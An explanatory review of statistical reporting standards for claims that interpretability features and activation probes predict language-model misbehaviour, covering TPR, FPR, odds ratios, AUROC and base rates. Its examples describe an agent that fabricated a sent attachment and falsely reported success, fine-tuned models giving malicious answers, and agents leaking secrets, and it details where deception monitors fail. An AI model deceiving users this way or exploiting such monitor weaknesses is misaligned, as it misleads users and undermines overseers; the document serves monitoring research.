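# Statistical reporting standards for claims that interpretability features predict model misbehaviour

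## What does it mean to say that a feature predicts misbehaviour?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an output. Researchers who apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, sometimes report that a signal inside the model accompanies misbehaviour such as lying to a user or giving harmful advice. AI companies also publish such findings. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described concealment features that were active while early versions of the model covered up rule violations.

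Saying that a feature "predicts" misbehaviour is the usual shorthand for at least five different claims, some much easier to support than others. To tell them apart, we need a few terms for the signals and the behaviour.

### Activations, features and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Most of the signals discussed here come from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The list for one token at one layer is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space defines a weighted sum of the numbers.

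A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. Single numbers in the list rarely line up with single concepts, so researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network that they train to rewrite the activations as a combination of many units, called latents, with only a few active at a time. In the form that Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, sets out, the SAE turns an activation vector $x$ into latent values $f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x)$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and training minimises

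$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} |f_j(x)|.$$

The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The second is large when many latents are active, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Enkhbayar's SAE has 32,768 latents for one layer of a very small model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o, which has 2.1 million latents. A feature "fires" on a token when its latent's value is above zero, or above some higher cut-off.

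SAE latents get their names after training, when a person or, increasingly, a language model looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and guesses what they share. The name is therefore a hypothesis about the latent, and the fit can be loose. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers picked latents by keywords such as "deception" and then adjusted them. Only three adjustments affected lying, and one of those used a latent named "Articles and linking words in formal declarations".

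A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations with known labels, whereas an SAE normally learns its latents without labels. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes one of the simplest versions. The probe direction is $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, where $\mu^+$ is the mean activation over examples with the behaviour and $\mu^-$ is the mean over examples without it. The score of a new activation $x$ is $\theta^\top x$. This gives one score per token, so the researcher also has to choose how to reduce these to a single score, for instance by taking the average, the last or the highest.

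### Cases, controls and the base rate

A transcript is one complete recorded interaction, with one or more turns. A case is an output or transcript that the study's labelling procedure marks as showing the misbehaviour, and a control is one it marks as not showing it. The labels must not be derived from the feature, or the study is circular.

Deception is hard to label. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents through simulated errands in email, shopping and payment apps while something in the task put pressure on them. In one errand, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return-label email to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The first transcript is a control and the second is a case,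 even though the second scored higher on task completion.

Zhang and colleagues sorted transcripts at scale using a judge, a language model that labels outputs. The judge extracts what the agent told the user, compares it with what the agent had done and seen by that turn, and checks for false claims, omissions of facts the agent already knew, and evasive wording about a known problem. An honestly reported failure does not count as deception. The judge votes three times on each transcript, and the researchers keep uncertain verdicts separate from non-deceptive ones.

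Other studies define misbehaviour differently. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs its judge to exclude ordinary mistakes, transparent fiction, harmless omissions, and harmful advice that the model gives openly. Such advice would be a control in a study of deception, but quite possibly a case in the study by Wang and colleagues, whose judge looks for malicious intent to harm or control humans and for the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Readers therefore need to see the labelling rule to know what it means to say that a feature is associated with "misbehaviour".

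The base rate is the share of all outputs in a stated population that are cases, and it depends heavily on the population. Using the same set of pressured tasks and the same judge, Zhang and colleagues counted 114 deceptive transcripts among 459 clear verdicts for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.8%) and none among 472 for Claude Opus 5. The researchers designed the tasks to elicit deception, so these base rates don't estimate how often either model deceives people in everyday use.

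A researcher can turn a feature's or probe's score into an alarm by setting a threshold and flagging everything above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of controls flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

The choice of threshold can change the TPR greatly. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for false claims on 37 cases and 295 controls. All were transcripts from Gemini, which they replayed through a second model to read that model's activations. The probe caught 7 of the 37 cases with the threshold set at a 1% FPR, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. A report could truthfully give this probe's TPR as 19%, 57% or 100%, so a TPR is nearly meaningless without its FPR.

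These two rates can't be compared directly because they use different units. The TPR is the share of transcripts flagged, while the FPR is the share of neutral turns flagged. Transcripts in the benchmark average 16 turns, each of which could raise a false alarm, so the share of honest transcripts with at least one false alarm could be higher than 2%. How much higher depends on whether the false alarms are concentrated in a few transcripts or spread over many.

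### Five claims that share one verb

"The feature predicts misbehaviour" may mean any of the following.

1. The feature was active in some bad episodes. This needs only the recorded activations from those episodes and a stated cut-off for "active".
2. The feature is active more often in cases than in controls. This needs the number of firings and the total number of items in both groups.
3. The feature separates cases from controls. This needs the TPR and FPR at a stated threshold, on cases and controls that played no part in choosing the feature or the threshold.
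4. The feature forecasts misbehaviour in ordinary use. This needs a trial on a representative stream of ordinary outputs, with feature and threshold fixed beforehand and a count of how many alarms turn out to be right and how many cases raise no alarm.
5. The feature causes the misbehaviour. This needs an intervention that changes the feature's activity, leaves the rest of the set-up alone and changes how often the misbehaviour occurs.

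A feature can be more active in cases than in controls without separating the two well. Suppose it fires in 12% of cases and 10% of controls. With enough data, a researcher could be nearly certain that the difference is real, but an alarm based on the feature would still miss 88% of cases and flag 10% of controls.

Good separation on one dataset also does not guarantee good prediction on another. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using pairs of prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. On fresh items from the same source, one of their five probes ranked every case above every control. On role-playing scenarios, where the model had a reason to lie and the lie was in the answer itself, the same probe ranked the case higher in only about 71% of case-control pairs (chance would give 50%), and this was the best result of the five. Role-playing scenarios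 are also constructed tests, and ordinary use could differ even more from the training data.

Wang and colleagues make some version of nearly all five claims about a single latent. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on bad advice in narrow areas such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. One latent, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Its activity rose notably more after training on incorrect advice than after training on correct advice, and the size of the rise separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although those models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only once the bad share reached 25%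 for health advice and 75% for code. For the causal claim, the researchers showed that adding the latent's direction to the activations raised misalignment and subtracting it lowered misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since reported the same two-way control in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*.

These results are strong, but they classify whole fine-tuned models. The perfect separation is based on the latent's average change in activation over 44 test prompts. According to a caption in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, the latent's change in activation "can predict emergent misalignment", which is a fair description for models. The separation result does not test whether the latent can pick out one bad answer among a thousand from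 the same model. The early rise at 5% bad data is likewise a forecast about training runs. A company that wanted to monitor live conversations would need different data.

### Why "it fired in all five incidents" is weak evidence

Suppose a developer finds five serious incidents and reports that a deception feature fired in all five. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the feature fires when nothing is wrong, which the developer has not reported.

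Firing rates vary widely between latents. Enkhbayar lists ten latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative, and their firing rates over 4,096 review sentences run from 5.2% to 74.2%. (Enkhbayar considered only the 512 most active latents, so most latents in that SAE probably fire less often.) If two supposed deception features had those rates but had nothing to do with deception, the more active one would fire in all five incidents with probability $0.742^5 \approx 0.22$, and the less active one with probability $0.052^5$, or about 4 in ten million. A report that a feature fired in "five out of five" incidents therefore doesn't show whether the result is a routine coincidence or a remarkable event unless it also gives the feature's firing rate.

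Long transcripts make this problem worse, because researchers often count a feature as active if it fires anywhere in the transcript, and incidents tend to come from long transcripts. A feature that fired at random on one token in 1,000 would fire at least once in about 86% of 2,000-token transcripts. Real features fire in bursts, so the figure for them is lower, but a feature that fires on few tokens can easily appear in many transcripts.

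*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), for example, takes its features from a close relative of the SAE and ranks ten "deception features" by how often they occurred. "Obscuring information" is first with 95 occurrences out of 100, "Negation and inability" is second with 91, and "negation" is last with 55. The table lists each feature's name, occurrences and layer, but not how often the same feature fires on honest text. A count of 95 out of 100 might be informative for a feature about obscuring information, but the counts for negation may well be what any 100 passages of English would give, since ordinary writing is full of "not" and "cannot".

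Features whose labels suggest misbehaviour can also activate on harmless text. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a latent for psychological manipulation that activates on educational discussions of abuse as well as depictions of it, and another that activates on fictional villains such as Sauron. In one of the study's two models, the latents selected as relevant to misalignment also activated more strongly after fine-tuning on good data, though the increase was smaller than after fine-tuning on bad data. Comparing incidents with small talk would make such latents look far more specific to misbehaviour than they are.

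### A small invented table

The remedy is to count how often the feature fires both in transcripts with the misbehaviour and in transcripts without it. Suppose a team collects 100 transcripts in which a model deceived its user and 1,000 in which it did not. The team sets the firing threshold in advance and records whether the feature fires in each transcript.

| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---:|---:|
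| Feature fires | 60 | 50 |
| Feature does not fire | 40 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

The team chose how many transcripts of each kind to collect, so the ratio of 100 to 1,000 carries no information about the base rate. The columns do give a TPR of 60/100, or 60%, and an FPR of 50/1,000, or 5%.

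## Which association statistics should be reported?

For a feature that either fires or doesn't, a reader can compute every common measure of association from four counts, so a report should print those counts first. In the invented table, they are $a = 60$ cases in which the feature fires, $b = 50$ controls in which it fires, $c = 40$ cases in which it doesn't, and $d = 950$ controls in which it doesn't.

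### Risks and odds

People usually want to know how much more often the model misbehaves when the feature fires. In the table, 60 of the 110 transcripts with a firing are cases (54.5%), against 40 of the 990 without one (4.0%). The risk difference subtracts one share from the other, and the risk ratio divides them:

$$\text{RD} = \frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{c}{c+d} \approx 0.505, \qquad \text{RR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = 13.5.$$

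Neither the risk difference nor the risk ratio is enough alone. A risk difference of one percentage point could mean 51% against 50%, or 1.01% against 0.01%. A risk ratio of 13.5 could mean 54% against 4%, or two risks that are both too small to act on.

The odds ratio is less intuitive. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The feature's odds of firing are 60/40 = 1.5 among cases and 50/950 ≈ 0.053 among controls, and the odds ratio divides the first figure by the second:

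$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/c}{b/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{60 \times 950}{50 \times 40} = 28.5.$$

Now suppose the team collects ten times as many controls, and the feature again fires in 5% of them.

| | 1,000 controls | 10,000 controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controls in which the feature fires | 50 | 500 |
| Share of cases when it fires | 54.5% | 10.7% |
| Share of cases when it doesn't | 4.0% | 0.4% |
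| Risk difference | 50.5 points | 10.3 points |
| Risk ratio | 13.5 | 25.6 |
| Odds ratio | 28.5 | 28.5 |

Nothing about the model or the feature has changed, yet the risk difference has fallen by four fifths and the risk ratio has almost doubled. To see why, let $A, B, C, D$ be the four counts in the whole population, and suppose the team collects a fraction $s$ of all cases and a fraction $t$ of all controls. The sample then contains about $sA$, $tB$, $sC$ and $tD$ transcripts, and

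$$\text{OR} = \frac{sA \cdot tD}{tB \cdot sC} = \frac{AD}{BC}, \qquad \text{RR} = \frac{sA/(sA+tB)}{sC/(sC+tD)}.$$

The sampling fractions cancel in the odds ratio but not in the risk ratio, because each denominator in the risk ratio adds cases to controls, and the team chose how many of each to collect. Case-control data therefore support an odds ratio, but not a risk ratio unless the team knows the sampling fractions and can correct for them.

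As controls increasingly outnumber cases, the risk ratio rises towards the odds ratio (with a million controls in the same proportions, it would be 28.47). So if misbehaviour is rare in the population, even among outputs where the feature fires, the odds ratio is a good approximation to the population's risk ratio. If misbehaviour is common, an odds ratio of 28.5 does not mean that misbehaviour is 28.5 times as likely when the feature fires.

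The cancellation also requires that a control's chance of entering the sample not depend on whether the feature fires in it, a condition that is easy to break. If the team had filled its control group with small talk, on which the feature fires only 1% of the time, the odds ratio would have been 148.5, and it could not have been corrected algebraically.

An odds ratio also needs an interval. The usual method works on its logarithm, whose standard error is

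$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{a}+\tfrac{1}{b}+\tfrac{1}{c}+\tfrac{1}{d}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{60}+\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{40}+\tfrac{1}{950}} \approx 0.250.$$

The natural logarithm of the odds ratio, 28.5, is 3.350. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 2.859 and 3.841, and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 17 to 47. The calculation assumes that the 1,100 transcripts are independent. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smallest cells. If the feature had fired in no controls, the formula would divide by zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each cell, which would give an odds ratio of about 3,000 with an interval from roughly 180 to 49,000. A study that reports only the odds ratio of 3,000 omits the interval, which is more informative.

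The odds ratio's most serious weakness is that very different features can share one value. The invented feature has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5%, which gives an odds ratio of about 28.5. A feature that fires in 2.8% of cases and 0.1% of controls has about the same odds ratio, but misses nearly all cases. So does one that fires in 96.6% of cases and half of all controls, which would give its users an overwhelming number of false alarms. Reports should always give the TPR and FPR beside an odds ratio.

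### When the signal has a strength

A yes/no table discards how strongly the feature fired. The standardised mean difference (SMD) keeps that information. It divides the gap between the two groups' average activations by a pooled standard deviation:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s_p}, \qquad s_p^2 = \frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2},$$

where $\bar{x}$, $s$ and $n$ are a group's mean, standard deviation and size, with subscript 1 for cases and 0 for controls. This works well when the scores form two bell curves of similar width. SAE latents look nothing like that. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9b that has 16,384 latents, of which 408 are active at once on average. The average latent in it is therefore zero about 97.5% of the time.

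The mean of such a latent is the share of inputs on which it fires multiplied by its average value when it fires, so a mean difference does not show which of the two differs between groups. For example, in the same 100 cases and 1,000 controls, latent A might fire in 60% of cases and 5% of controls, always with the value 1, while latent B has the value 55 in one case and is zero everywhere else. Both have a mean difference of 0.55. Dividing by the spread helps somewhat, as the SMD is 2.16 for A and 0.33 for B. But most readers would take 0.33 for a small shift across all the cases, when B is zero in 99 of the 100. The SMD also depends on the number of controls if the two groups differ in spread. With 10,000 controls, A's rises to 2.47. Reports should therefore give both how often the latent fires in each group and how strongly it fires when it does.

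Researchers often choose features by the difference in means between groups. Tyagi and Heimersheim did so, and they acknowledge that this rule might favour a latent with large values that separates the groups badly over one with small values that separates them well.

The AUROC avoids the problem of scale because it uses only the ranking. With $S_1$ the score of a random case and $S_0$ that of a random control,

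$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 indicates chance performance and 1 indicates perfect ranking. The second term can greatly affect the result for a sparse latent. For latent A, 41% of case-control pairs are ties, mostly because both values are zero. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUROC of 0.775, while code that mistakenly counted each as a full success would return 0.98.

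The AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of cases to controls or on any one threshold, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones with an FPR of 30% or 60% that no monitoring team would accept. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, this averaging loses no information, because the AUROC then determines the TPR at every FPR. Tsatsos (2026) gives the conversion in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*: $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Under that assumption, which real scores may not meet, an AUROC of 0.979 means $d' \approx 2.88$ and a TPR of about 71% at an FPR of 1%.

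The TPR at a fixed FPR looks directly at the strict end. Choose the threshold $t_\alpha$ that a share $\alpha$ of controls exceed, and report

$$\text{TPR}_\alpha = P(S_1 > t_\alpha).$$

The TPR at a fixed FPR $\alpha$ is the statistic closest to how a monitor would be used, but it is also the most fragile. With 300 controls and $\alpha = 1\%$, the three highest-scoring controls determine the threshold. This statistic can also disagree with the AUROC about which of two methods is better, so a report should give both. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam detectors on one to ten examples of spam, with either an equal number of ordinary emails or many more. When they tested the five best types of probe on text-message spam, a kind absent from training, the additional ordinary emails raised the AUROC by 0.012 on average but lowered the TPR at 1% FPR by 0.031.

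### AgentDecept: high AUROC, low TPR

The two statistics can be far apart, as they are for the AgentDecept probes. Zhang and colleagues replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained logistic-regression probes on its layer-27 activations. They trained one probe for each kind of deception that their judge checks for: false claims (falsification), omissions and evasive wording. Real examples of the last two were scarce, so they used Gemini 3.8 Flash to write additional deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 templates. A transcript's score is the highest score of any token in the agent's text.

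| Target | Cases / controls | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False claims | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

At a 1% FPR, the falsification probe misses four in five cases, despite an AUROC of 0.979 that suggests near-perfect detection. The combined detector, which raises an alarm when any of the three probes crosses its threshold, does worse although it covers only two more cases. This may be because each probe can raise a false alarm, so all three need stricter thresholds to keep the overall FPR at 1%. With only two extra cases, the experiment provides almost no evidence about how well the probes detect omissions or evasions.

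The TPRs here are per transcript, but the FPRs are per neutral turn. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of honest transcripts of average length. The other figures in the table suggest that the share was lower. Let $F$ be the share of honest transcripts that the falsification probe flags at its 2% threshold. At every stricter threshold its TPR is no higher than 56.8%, so the AUROC can be at most $0.568F + (1 - F)$. For the AUROC to reach 0.979, $F$ must be no more than about 5%. Either the false alarms are concentrated in a few honest transcripts, or the AUROC wasn't calculated from transcript scores. Counting the honest transcripts with at least one false alarm would settle the question and give the per-transcript FPR that should be reported with a per-transcript TPR.

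### Fixing the threshold in advance

Choosing the threshold after seeing the test scores makes the result look better than it is. Suppose a team tests a probe on 100 controls, sets the threshold just above the highest score and reports an FPR of zero. A new control from the same source has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the threshold's expected FPR is about 1%. A company that screens a million honest conversations should therefore expect about 10,000 false alarms, not zero. The same problem affects the cut-off at which an SAE latent counts as "firing". Researchers should set both kinds of threshold on separate data and keep them fixed during testing.

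A threshold chosen on one dataset may fail on the next, so researchers should test it on new data rather than re-tune it without saying so. Tsatsos trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four open-weight models, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. He set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. The same thresholds caught between 19% and 34% of toxic prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, a drop he would have missed if he had chosen the thresholds on OR-Bench.

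*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used one default cut-off, a predicted probability of 0.5, for several kinds of deception probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. In one test, the model answered multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts and sometimes contradicted its established belief. Three probes on the same layer had AUROCs of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.62, but their TPRs at the default cut-off were 96%, 39% and 0%. The probes rank the answers about equally well, and the cut-off falls in a different place on each probe's scale.

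The direction of the score also needs to be fixed before the labels are seen. When the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the logistic-regression probe in the same study had an AUROC of 0.14, far below chance, because it usually ranked honest answers above deceptive ones. Moustafa and colleagues reported the 0.14, but a researcher who reversed the sign after seeing the labels could report 0.86 and make the probe look like an impressive detector.

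### What should a feature be compared with?

All the statistics so far compare a feature with chance. A feature can do much better than chance just by tracking which words appear in the text, so a report should also give the same statistic for a text-only classifier trained on the same examples.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that activations may add little predictive accuracy beyond what the prompt's text provides. Their probes distinguished malicious from benign prompts with over 98% accuracy when training and test data came from the same sources, but a Naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. They then had a language model make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, for example by changing a request for a bomb recipe to a request for a bread recipe. A probe on Gemma-3-4b-it still labelled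 about three quarters of the harmless prompts made from one dataset as malicious.

XSTest deliberately puts alarming words in both classes, and the activation probes do better there than classifiers that see only the text. The best of Tsatsos's text-only classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench, the text classifier fell to 0.640 and the probes to between 0.669 and 0.840, so for one of the four models the probe's advantage was only 0.03. These studies concern harmful requests from users, not misbehaviour by the model, but the same risk applies to misbehaviour because transcripts in which an agent lies about a failed task probably contain more error messages than transcripts in which all went well.

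AgentDecept needs a text-only baseline more than most studies do, because GLM-4.7-Flash received only the text of Gemini's transcripts and the probe therefore had no access to anything in Gemini that the text did not show. The results table has no text-only classifier. Even a word-count classifier would be a weak baseline, since a company could have a capable language model read the transcript. In comparisons described in *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes matched or outperformed such text-reading monitors at predicting unsafe responses from a model's written reasoning, but access to internals gave an automated alignment auditor no advantage.

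The other necessary baseline for an SAE feature is a dense probe trained on the full activations. The SAE computes its latents from those activations, and a team with enough labelled cases to test a latent usually has enough to train a probe. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate a correlation on training data as weak evidence for a predictive claim and performance on held-out data against a relevant baseline as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they ask for tests of generalisation, calibration, confounding and leakage, and a baseline that received the same supervision.

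Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They assembled 113 yes/no classification tasks, from grammaticality to whether a headline made the front page, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They built each SAE probe by fitting a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

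The researchers evaluated SAE probes on 113 tasks by imagining a practitioner who has a "quiver" of methods, picks the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and only then looks at its test score. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the quiver raised that test score. This avoids the many lucky wins that would come from trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test scores. With ample balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, where sparse features might have helped. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when training data was mislabelled and worse when test inputs differed in kind from the training data.

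A weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of SAE probes. When both the SAE probes and the baselines used only the last token of each text, the SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when the researchers let them take each latent's maximum over all tokens but still limited the baselines to the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

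Some single latents also scored well by relying on superficial features of the text. One separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops, and the AI texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often. Another detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French.

Kantamneni and colleagues do not present their results as a judgment on SAEs in general, and few of their tasks resemble deception. Gallifant and colleagues, also in 2025, had found that on safety-related data, SAE classifiers outperformed baselines that used a single token. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement to those baselines, because the two studies also differ in models, data and feature selection.

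Later results on safety tasks are no more decisive. Moustafa and colleagues tested deception probes on Gemma-2-27B and found that SAE features performed about as well as raw activations. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) tested how well SAE latents distinguish benign prompts from harmful ones that Gemma-2-2B refused. Three quantities derived from each of 50 latents gave a score of 0.788, while the plain activations of the same latents gave 0.657. The gain over the dense baseline was larger, at 24.2 points, but that baseline was a single difference-of-means direction, which is much easier to beat than a probe trained on the full activations.

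## How does the base rate of misbehaviour change what an alarm means?

The TPR and FPR give the chance of an alarm when we already know whether a transcript is a case. Someone who receives an alarm knows that the feature fired and wants to know how likely the transcript is to be a case. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, and it depends on the base rate.

Let $\pi$ be the base rate in a stream of $N$ transcripts. There are $\pi N$ cases, of which the feature flags $\pi N \cdot \text{TPR}$, and $(1-\pi)N$ controls, of which it flags $(1-\pi)N \cdot \text{FPR}$. Dividing the flagged cases by everything flagged gives Bayes' rule for an alarm:

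$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Here is the result for the invented feature, with its TPR of 60% and FPR of 5%, in streams of 100,000 transcripts.

| Base rate | Cases flagged | Controls flagged | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 30,000 | 2,500 | 92.3% | 77.5% |
| 1 in 11 (the invented sample) | 5,455 | 4,545 | 54.5% | 91.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 4,950 | 10.8% | 94.7% |
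| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 4,995 | 1.2% | 95.0% |

The 54.5% precision reflects the team's choice of one case for every ten controls. If the base rate were 1 in 1,000, nearly 99 of every 100 alarms from the same feature would be false.

As misbehaviour becomes rarer, the PPV falls sharply but accuracy, the share of all transcripts classified correctly, rises, because controls that raise no alarm make up more of the transcripts. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. PPV and accuracy measured on an artificially balanced set therefore apply only to that set, and researchers must recompute them for the population in which they intend to use the feature.

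An alarm with a PPV of 1.2% can still be useful. The 5,055 flagged transcripts contain 60 of the 100 cases, so a team can find 60% of the misbehaviour by reading only the flagged 5% of transcripts. The same PPV would be intolerable if each alarm shut down a customer's agent.

### Do the TPR and FPR carry over?

Recomputing the PPV for a new population assumes that the TPR and FPR stay the same there, which is true only if the new cases and controls resemble the ones in the test. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) nevertheless states as a general rule that the two rates, unlike precision, transfer between populations.

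Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much the mix of controls affects PPV. Their detectors read records of an agent's tool calls, rather than its activations, for signs that planted instructions had taken it over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its PPV would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. That figure assumes the benchmark's mix of controls, 27% of which were deliberately difficult. The detector flagged 38.7% of the difficult controls and 11.8% of the ordinary ones, so its PPV would be 3.9% with only difficult controls and 11.7% with only ordinary ones. The paper also audited eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of their mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

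Activation probes have the same problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short everyday coding prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, the PPV would be only about 1.3%, even using the lower error rate in each pair. They accounted for the rarity of attacks when choosing their thresholds, counting a false alarm on everyday traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

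### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of an alarm. The invented feature fires 12 times as often in cases as in controls, so an alarm multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 12. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds rise from 1:999 to 12:999, so the PPV is still only 1.2%. A PPV of 50% would require a likelihood ratio of 999, so even a detector that caught every case would need an FPR of about 0.1%.

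The absence of an alarm also has a likelihood ratio, $(1-\text{TPR})/(1-\text{FPR})$, which is 0.42 for the invented feature. Dividing the alarm's likelihood ratio of 12 by 0.42 gives the feature's odds ratio, 28.5. Because the odds ratio combines the evidence from an alarm with the evidence from its absence, a reader can't recover the PPV from it. The three features that shared an odds ratio of about 28.5 in the previous section have alarm likelihood ratios of 12, 28 and 1.9.

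A detector can have a high TPR and still have a poor likelihood ratio. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, some models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but their PPV at a 2% base rate was below 3%. By Bayes' rule, they must also have flagged more than half of the good citations.

People often assume that a stricter threshold makes alarms more trustworthy. It does so only if it raises the likelihood ratio, which means that the TPR must fall proportionally less than the FPR. For the AgentDecept falsification probe that Zhang and colleagues tested, tightening the FPR from 5% to 2% raises the ratio from 20 to 28. Tightening it further to 1% halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the detected cases, and the ratio drops to 19. (These ratios are only indicative, because the TPR is per transcript and the FPR per turn.)

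### Turns, calls and transcripts

The base rate, TPR and FPR must all refer to the same unit. Suppose a probe has an FPR of 2% per turn and its false alarms are independent across turns. A 20-turn transcript with no misbehaviour has no false alarms with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, so the probe flags about 33% of these transcripts. For $n$ turns and an FPR of $p$ per turn, the FPR per transcript is $1-(1-p)^n$.

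In practice, false alarms on different turns are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits without assuming independence. The false alarm rate per transcript can be as low as $p$, when a transcript's turns all raise false alarms together, or as high as $np$ (capped at 1). A 2% FPR per turn could therefore mean that from 2% to 40% of innocent 20-turn transcripts raise an alarm.

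*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) is one of the few probe studies in which misbehaviour occurs at its natural rate, and it counts both flagged calls and flagged transcripts. An agent running on Qwen3-32B held a secret, such as a deployment token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent pressed it for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before the model generated any text in a call, a probe on its activations predicted whether that call would leak the secret. An exact text search then showed whether it had.

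In the test set, 38 of 1,825 calls leaked, a base rate of 2.1%. Raghav had set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls in separate episodes where nobody asked for the secret. At that threshold, the probe caught 31 of the 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes without a leak. Only 24% of the flagged calls were leaks, although the probe's AUROC was 0.98.

This base rate is more realistic than that of a balanced set, but it still comes from agents under sustained pressure from a colleague. If 1 call in 1,000 leaked in ordinary use and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, the PPV would be about 1.5%.

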